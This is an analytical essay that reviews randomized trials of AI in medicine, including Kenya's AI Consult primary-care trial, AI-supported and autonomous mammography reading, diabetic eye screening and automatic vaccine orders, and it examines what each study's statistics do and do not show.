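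In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried a more structured way for physicians and AI to work together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticize both. Seventy physicians in two groups worked on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used, with the same scoring. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other 43 answered first, then saw it and could revise.

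| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The 75% is the second group's score on its own first answers. Its 7-point gain could partly come from reconsidering the case, since no group revised its answers without AI for comparison. This does not affect the 10-point advantage of the physicians who saw the AI first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, though physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

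The order in which the physician and the AI answered also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI seems to have been influenced by the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

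Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over the earlier trial, because GPT-4 alone and physicians without AI each scored about the same in both trials. But they did not randomly assign any physicians to the ordinary chatbot, and their physicians had more experience with generative AI (39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial). The physicians still did no better with AI than the AI did alone.

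Both experiments probably overstate how well the model would perform in practice. Someone had already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for letting a model diagnose without a physician's oversight.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's AI Consult checks the clinical officer's work during the visit.

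*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends the clinician's notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications, and moves on. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action, usually within a few seconds. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red appears as a pop-up about a safety-critical problem, such as missing vital signs. The clinician must open and acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can leave the patient's care unchanged.

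Penda had to work out when to run the check. It considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits from the last seven weeks found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

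### The Kenyan outcome trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in the same clinics four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the record system with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients, who did not know which group their clinician was in.

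The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

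Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). However, after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Public accounts of the trial report different results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

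Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, but the likely reason is that the two groups had patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this could reverse the result:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
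|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without AI | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |
| Failures with AI | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

AI reduces treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without AI.

The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, since it mostly compares clinicians at the same clinic and was the trial's main analysis. But with fewer than 200 failures spread over 103 clinicians, a few clinicians with unusual patients could shift it. Separate estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, making the estimates more alike.

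### Better notes, similar prescribing

The family physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 for completeness (1.24 to 2.27).

Prescribing did not clearly change. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with AI and 79% without it, and the odds of correct antibiotic use were similar (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55). Only 315 patients had a fever that high, so the trial could have missed a sizable improvement. Clinicians with AI diagnosed new hypertension in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without it, a difference that could also be chance. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, which cost 4 cents per patient to run. However, the researchers did not decide to examine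 costs until after the trial.

Clinicians' notes can improve more than the care they describe. AI Consult reads the notes, prompts clinicians for missing details and lets them copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer who sees only the record may rate the care more highly because the notes are better written.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found signs of this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after reading an LLM's feedback. A physician examined the same patients and later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. The physician provided all the treatment, so the study could not measure the effect of the advice on patients' health.

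The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests did not show a clear benefit either. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

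These health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and were seeing many patients they would normally refer to a doctor. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that care improved as much as an odds ratio of 1.7 for better notes suggests.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's outputs that had triggered red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

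The reviewers judged 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians ignored the alerts altogether in only 232 cases, less than a third of that number. In at least 289 of the unjustified decisions, clinicians must have followed only part of the advice, even if the reviewers objected to all 232 of those cases and to all 195 in which clinicians followed the advice fully. The true number is probably higher, since few of the alerts gave bad advice. For instance, a clinician might add a missing detail to the notes but keep a doubtful prescription.

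Clinicians made too little use of advice that the reviewers considered sound more often than they relied too heavily on the alerts, so automation bias does not seem to have been the main problem. The reviewers could be wrong in some cases, because they were not in the room and a clinician may have had a good but unrecorded reason for disregarding an alert. In Korom and colleagues' study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

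### Why patients did not clearly benefit

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which would be an unusually large effect for a pop-up. If AI Consult lowered failures from 2% to 1.5%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The sample-size formula given earlier, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, suggests that a reliable test of that difference would need about 32,000 patients. The trial had 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest effect on hospitalization or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

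Fourteen days may also be too short to capture some benefits. NPR describes a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinician assumed he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, he might have recovered from his cold and counted as a success at day 14 with the defect undetected. This is a single story, but the trial could easily miss this kind of benefit.

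The advice may have had less effect because clinicians did not always follow it. In the first weeks of Korom and colleagues' study, 35–40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where clinicians were not shown the alerts. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The later trial used no extra incentives, so the same coaching might have improved its result. But even with coaching, the earlier study found no clear improvement in how patients felt.

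Better decisions may affect outcomes less in primary care than in hospitals. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Good care might also look worse on some measures. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medication went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medication. Some patients may have wanted a drug they did not need and gone elsewhere when the clinician refused. If such patients returned to a clinic with the same symptoms during the trial, they could have counted as treatment failures.

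Clinicians in the control group had probably learned from AI too. Penda had offered an earlier version of AI Consult to all its clinicians in 2024, and some of the control group may have used the newer version in the study that had just ended. In that study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians had started to avoid common mistakes. Any such improvement that lasted would make the two groups in the trial more alike.

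The trial's size alone is enough to explain the lack of a clear result, so the other explanations need not be true. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but clinicians would still have to act on its advice. There is little other trial evidence yet. The University of Birmingham calls this one of the first randomized trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomized trials from 2026, both of chatbots.

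### What automatic action would have changed

The trial compared advice with no advice, so it cannot show what would have happened if the AI's recommendations had taken effect automatically. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the alerts with patients whose clinicians ignored them would not show this either, for the same reason as with the TREWS sepsis alert.

Much of AI Consult's advice needed a person to carry it out. Software can cancel a prescription or order a blood test, but someone has to take a missing temperature, ask about earlier illnesses or listen to a baby's heart. An automatic version could therefore have acted on only some of the alerts, and the trial did not report results for those alerts separately.

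If the AI had acted on those alerts itself, it would have carried out the good advice that clinicians ignored, but also the bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the 2024 version. They judged that 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians kept 48 of these out of the final record but adopted the other 67 at least partly. Follow-up found no harm to those patients.

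Clinicians were therefore an unreliable safeguard, but automatic action would have removed it. In the same review, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of visits, although the reviewers rated 86% of its responses as helpful. If the AI had acted automatically, more of its helpful advice would have taken effect, but so would the 48 harmful recommendations that clinicians rejected. Neither study measured how much good advice typically helps a patient or how much bad advice harms one, so the studies don't show which effect would be larger.

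## Screening images read with AI and by AI alone

Screening is easier to automate than the primary care advice in the Kenyan trial because the task is to answer one narrow question about an image, the answer is usually "normal", and acting on a normal result mostly means sending a letter. This has allowed researchers to compare AI working alone with AI working alongside radiologists, sometimes on the same images.

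Most of this research is on mammography, which uses X-rays to screen for breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. If both consider it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the scan and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans.

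### Where AI enters the reading

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, describes three broad uses of AI: marking images, deciding how many radiologists should read them, and acting as an independent second reader. Some programs for sorting scans leave the lowest-risk ones to the AI alone. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers took another look at scans that the AI had flagged from women the usual readers had decided not to recall.

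| Use of AI | What the AI does | Who reads a scan that the AI considers normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Highlights suspicious areas | The usual radiologists |
| Safety net | Flags scans after the usual reading | The usual radiologists |
| Sorting | Sets the number of radiologists | Usually one radiologist |
| Replacing a reader | Reads independently of one radiologist | One radiologist |
| Reading alone | Issues normal results itself | No one |

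Only the last arrangement is autonomous, and only for normal results. In all the mammography studies described here, radiologists still decided whom to recall.

### Fewer readings and more cancers in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms by risk and to mark suspicious areas. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, whose mammograms were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The AI group had 46,345 readings, 44% fewer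 than the 83,231 in the comparison group.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years if the woman is not screened again. Often the woman has noticed a lump. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan, while others grew afterwards.

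The interval cancer rate is closer to a patient outcome than the cancer detection rate is. Finding harmless cancers (overdiagnosis) raises the detection rate but doesn't lower the interval cancer rate, which falls only if screening finds cancers that would soon have been diagnosed anyway. The interval cancer rate is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, since some interval cancers are curable.

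*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the trial, which covered about 106,000 women. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarizes the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
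| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin that Gommers and colleagues had set. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89) or larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 versus 48), but the trial did not formally test these differences.

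Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It can rise just because screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many dangerous ones. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had the same interval cancer rate as the comparison group, its sensitivity would have been about 78%, so the higher detection rate alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

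AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. If these estimates are right, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. The rest would have been found at a later screening or never. The position paper considers the extra detections a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. The next round of screening could help to show whether the extra cancers were harmless, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI mostly found them early.

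Even MASAI was too small to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting that reduction, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, would take about 590,000 women per group. England launched a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it compared interval cancers in two equal groups, it would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

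MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists alone, so it provides only indirect evidence about autonomous reading. At least one radiologist read every scan.

### The same women, read four ways

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, allows a more direct comparison. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without knowing the others' opinions (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could work out from this what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

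| First readers | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 0.93 to 1.04) and led to 47% fewer recalls. It also found about as many of the more advanced cancers (78, against 77), meaning invasive ones that were larger than 2 cm or had reached the lymph nodes. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%, which was statistically significant.

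Compared with AI alone, AI and one radiologist made 15 more cancer diagnoses and recalled 680 more women without cancer, or about 45 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. There were only 39 more biopsies that found no cancer, so most of these women needed only more imaging. Some people would consider this a good trade, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a recall usually means a few anxious days or weeks. But the radiologist also had to examine more than 55,000 scans, and some of the 15 cancers might never have caused harm.

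"AI alone" describes only the first reading. Radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged and dismissed most of its false alarms, reducing 3,162 flagged scans to 861 recalls. If the AI had recalled women directly, it would have recalled more than three times as many.

The discussions may also have made the AI look worse than it was. When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the flag. Their follow-up paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had.

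The study could not compare interval cancers because every woman had all three readings. If the AI missed a woman's cancer and a radiologist found it, she got treatment, so the data cannot show whether that cancer would have caused symptoms before her next screening. Dembrower and colleagues also say that an AI-only program would need a way to consider earlier mammograms and current symptoms.

### Clearing low-risk scans without a radiologist

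A more cautious approach lets AI issue normal results only for the scans it scores as least suspicious. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this in AITIC, a study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the study used Transpara, the same program as MASAI. Transpara labeled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Two radiologists also read every scan without AI, so the researchers could compare the two strategies in the same women.

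The AI cleared 19,917 scans, which reduced the number of readings by 64%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the usual double reading. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or roughly 220 more women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the study's test for non-inferiority. OncoDaily reports that it did not, which must be right, because the rate rose by almost 15% and the margin was 5%.

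The 30 extra cancers came from scans that radiologists read with AI support. On those scans, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that the usual reading missed. Across all scans, it missed 24 that the usual reading found, including 11 on scans that the AI had cleared. Clearing scans can only lose cancers, because the strategy cannot find a cancer in a scan it has labeled normal.

| Part of the AI strategy | Cancers gained | Cancers lost | Net change |
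|---|---|---|---|
| AI clears low-risk scans | 0 | 11 | −11 |
| Radiologists read the rest with AI support | 54 | 13 | +41 |
| Whole strategy | 54 | 24 | +30 |

The advisory part of the strategy therefore found more cancers, and the autonomous part saved time. To find the 11 cancers missed in scans the AI cleared, pairs of radiologists would have had to do 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, whereas the usual double reading found one cancer for every 316 readings. So clearing scans could benefit patients overall if radiologists used the saved time well, for example by shortening the wait for biopsies. If the hospital employed fewer radiologists instead, the 11 cancers would still be missed and patients would not get that benefit.

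Radiologists read every scan in AITIC, so no woman relied on the AI alone. The study therefore shows which cancers radiologists found on the scans the AI cleared, but not what would have happened to the women if no one had read those scans. The cleared scans may also have included cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Nine of the 11 lost cancers were on tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Fewer than half the women had this kind of scan, so the AI may be less reliable at clearing tomosynthesis scans, although the numbers are small.

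*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a study of 30,724 older Norwegian tomosynthesis scans. AI sorting could have cut human reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. One part of Norway's current trial is more conservative, and one radiologist will still read scans that the AI rates as low or medium risk, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*.

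*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed studies of AI that clears normal chest X-rays. On average, the AI could clear 42.3% of X-rays, with a sensitivity of 97.8% (94.8 to 99.1%). At that sensitivity, it would wrongly clear about four of every 200 abnormal X-rays. The review reports sensitivities of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, but these come from other studies with different images and diseases, so the comparison is indirect.

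An AI system's accuracy can also change when it moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's NHS. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed during 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers connected the system to live screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan.

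This kind of shift matters more when the AI reads alone. If the threshold is too high, a radiologist who reads the same scans can still catch some of the missed cancers, and the hospital may notice that the AI is flagging too few scans. With automatic clearance, women whose cancers the AI misses get normal results, and the mistake might not be found until they develop symptoms. A hospital could reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. But in AITIC, only about one in 1,800 cleared scans had a detectable cancer. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain about three, so it would take a long time to detect a modest increase in missed cancers.

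### When a high score leads to an MRI

AI can also help decide who needs a different test. MRI can reveal cancers that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive and scarce to offer to everyone. The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used software to look for signs of risk in mammograms that radiologists had already read as normal. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the researchers invited women whose risk scores were in the top 6.9% and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no extra test.

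Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports the main results for 1,315 women. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly 3 women compared with 17. With so few cases, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

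In ScreenTrustMRI, MRI lowered the interval cancer rate by 19.4 per 1,000 women. The interval cancer rate under usual care in MASAI was just 1.76 per 1,000, so the software must have selected women at much higher risk than average. An earlier trial, DENSE, selected women with very dense breast tissue instead and reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000. AI therefore looks like a better way than breast density to choose women for MRI, but this comparison is indirect. ScreenTrustMRI randomly assigned MRI among women who all had high AI scores, so it did not compare methods of selection.

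The outcome also leaves out overdiagnosis, so if MRI led to unnecessary surgery for a small, harmless cancer, the trial would not count this as a failure.

### Eye exams during a diabetes visit

In eye screening, autonomous AI has helped mainly by making exams easier to get. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. People with diabetes need regular exams, but many never make the separate trip to an eye specialist. An autonomous system lets a clinic do the exam during an ordinary diabetes visit. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software interprets the photographs without a doctor. Within minutes, it either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another exam in a year.

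*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) describes the ACCESS trial. The trial randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at the clinic or a referral to an eye care provider plus education about why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the 83 in the referral group.

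Most of the referral group never saw a specialist, so the AI did not need to read images better than a specialist to achieve this. ACCESS also had no group whose photographs went to a human reader elsewhere. Such a group might have completed nearly as many exams, although an immediate result lets staff arrange the next appointment before the patient leaves. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of on-the-spot exams and automatic reading, and the convenience of an on-the-spot exam may account for most of it.

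Of the 25 people with abnormal AI results, 16 saw an eye care provider. About 18 people in the referral group saw one, so AI screening did not increase the number of young people who saw a provider. It identified those who most needed to go, though some of the abnormal results may have been false alarms. The trial did not measure whether the screening improved anyone's sight.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* (2023), Abràmoff and colleagues randomly assigned 105 days at a clinic in Bangladesh to use AI diagnosis or not. On AI days, patients with normal results could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on the others, an increase of about 40%. This would help patients if the clinic used the time saved to treat people who would otherwise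 have waited or gone without care, but the trial did not test whether patients ended up healthier.

Screening with both AI and human graders can cost less than screening with AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie et al., 2020) modeled the cost of eye screening in Singapore. It estimated that screening would cost $77 per patient a year with human graders, $66 with a fully automated system and $62 with a semi-automated one, in which people checked the images that the AI had flagged. Paying people to check these images adds to the cost, but they remove false alarms before patients make expensive visits to a specialist. The $4 difference between the AI options could easily disappear if the software became more accurate or graders' pay rose.

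In both versions, the AI cleared images it judged normal without human review, so the versions differed only in who checked the abnormal ones. ScreenTrustCAD's "AI alone" arrangement divided the work the same way, with radiologists discussing the scans that the AI flagged. Checking only flagged images takes much less work than checking them all and prevents many unnecessary referrals, but no one can catch the disease that the AI misses.

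### Autonomous skin triage in Britain

Some NHS hospitals use a similar system for patients whose family doctors have urgently referred them for possible skin cancer. A staff member photographs the mole or other lesion through a magnifying lens, and software called DERM classifies it. When a hospital uses DERM autonomously, patients whose lesions the software classes as harmless can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images. Dermatologists still assess the other patients.

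In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gathered more evidence. The institute wanted better data on how well DERM works autonomously, including in people with black or brown skin.

The published follow-up mainly measures accuracy, by comparing DERM's classifications with biopsies or dermatologists' diagnoses. This evidence is weakest for the patients the software discharges, who matter most to the case for autonomy. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a missed melanoma may go undetected for months or years. Hospitals could look for these cases by checking discharged patients against cancer registries. Researchers would also need a randomized trial to show whether shorter waits for the remaining patients lead to earlier treatment.

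### More polyps found in colonoscopy

AI for colonoscopy is advisory because the doctor decides whether to remove the polyps it marks. Sánchez considers colonoscopy and breast screening the areas with the strongest randomized evidence that AI improves diagnosis. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reports that AI increased the detection of polyps and adenomas by more than 20% across 40 randomized trials.

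Removing adenomas can prevent cancer, but most adenomas would never become cancerous, and small ones are especially unlikely to. If the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly small, a 20% increase in detection will prevent far fewer than 20% of the remaining cancers. Patients with more detected adenomas also tend to need repeat colonoscopies sooner, and each procedure takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding or injury.

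Measuring AI's effect on cancer directly would take a very large trial. If 0.5% of people develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy and AI lowers this to 0.45%, a trial would need to follow about 300,000 people per group for a decade to detect the difference. The existing trials measure what the doctor found during the colonoscopy rather than later cancers, so estimates of the cancers prevented come from models.

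A guideline panel in the *BMJ* weighed such estimates in 2025 and suggested not using AI detection routinely. This was a weak recommendation, meaning the panel thought informed patients could reasonably choose differently. Another reason for caution is that doctors who rely on AI may lose skill, though the evidence on this is mixed.

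## Orders placed by computer compared with reminders to doctors

The closest thing to a direct test of advice against automatic action was a vaccine study in 1998 and 1999. A computer at an urban public teaching hospital used one set of rules to find every patient due for an influenza or pneumococcal vaccine (the second protects against a common cause of pneumonia). For some patients it then reminded the doctor, and for others it ordered the vaccine itself.

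### Vaccines at discharge

Dexter, Perkins and colleagues (2004) report in *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders* that the trial covered 3,777 patients on six wards. The researchers randomized teams of physicians instead of individual patients, according to The Hospitalist's *Other Literature of Interest* (2005).

In the reminder group, a suggested vaccine order appeared on the screen while the doctor was entering other orders, and nothing happened unless the doctor placed it. In the other group, the computer sent the order to a nurse when the patient was leaving the hospital, and according to AHRQ, no physician had to sign it.

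The software ordered the vaccine without a doctor's approval, but the nurse or the patient could still decline it. The nurse asked each patient whether they wanted the vaccine, had already had it or might be allergic to it, according to *Standing Orders Put Flu Shots on Radar* (Baker, 2004).

With automatic orders, 42% of eligible patients received the influenza vaccine, compared with 30% with reminders. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the figures were 51% and 31%. Clement McDonald, the senior researcher, told Baker that some doctors may have been in a hurry to discharge the patient or distracted by other work, and that a reminder gave them "an easy opportunity to say no." Some may also have known that the patient did not want the vaccine. Nurses recorded patient refusal as the most common reason for not vaccinating someone, so placing more orders by computer could not have reached most of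 the patients who remained unvaccinated.

Besides removing the need for approval, the trial sent the automatic orders to nurses instead of doctors, much as the deterioration alerts went to rapid response teams. The orders also arrived at discharge, when the nurse was already preparing the patient to leave. McDonald thought that computers worked better in combination with nurses than with physicians. A third group, in which nurses got a reminder at discharge and could choose whether to order the vaccine, would have shown how much of the gain came from giving nurses the job.

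### How much the reminder had already achieved

An earlier trial at the same hospital compared reminders with no reminders (Dexter, Perkins and colleagues, 2001, *A computerized reminder system to increase the use of preventive care*). With reminders, doctors ordered the influenza vaccine for 51.4% of eligible patients, compared with 1.0% without them. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the figures were 35.8% and 0.8%.

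Assuming that about 1% of patients would have been vaccinated without any prompt, reminders raised influenza vaccination by about 29 percentage points in the later trial, and automatic orders added another 12. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the gains were about 30 and 20 points. The comparison is partly indirect because the 1% comes from the earlier trial, but it suggests that reminders accounted for more than half of the total increase.

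The reminders were unusually good. An earlier reminder trial at the hospital had failed, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, so the researchers redesigned the software to prepare an order that a doctor could accept or decline with one keystroke.

Coyle and Currie (2004), in *Improving the rates of inpatient pneumococcal vaccination*, found a much wider gap between reminders and standing orders. Standing orders are advance instructions that let staff treat anyone who meets set criteria. The study compared three wards at another hospital over four months. On one ward, a pharmacist activated standing orders for eligible patients who agreed to the vaccine. On the second, the pharmacist activated computerized reminders to physicians, and the third continued its usual practice.

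Staff vaccinated 73% of eligible patients on the ward with standing orders and 15% on the ward with reminders. Patients' reluctance does not explain the difference, because among those who had accepted the vaccine, 41 of 42 received it with standing orders and 8 of 35 with reminders.

The study was small and did not randomize patients or wards, so more motivated nurses on one ward could have affected the result. A pharmacist also started the process, so the study tested bypassing the physician more than it tested autonomous software. Still, the contrast with Dexter and colleagues' trial suggests that the advantage of automatic orders depends partly on how good the competing reminder is.

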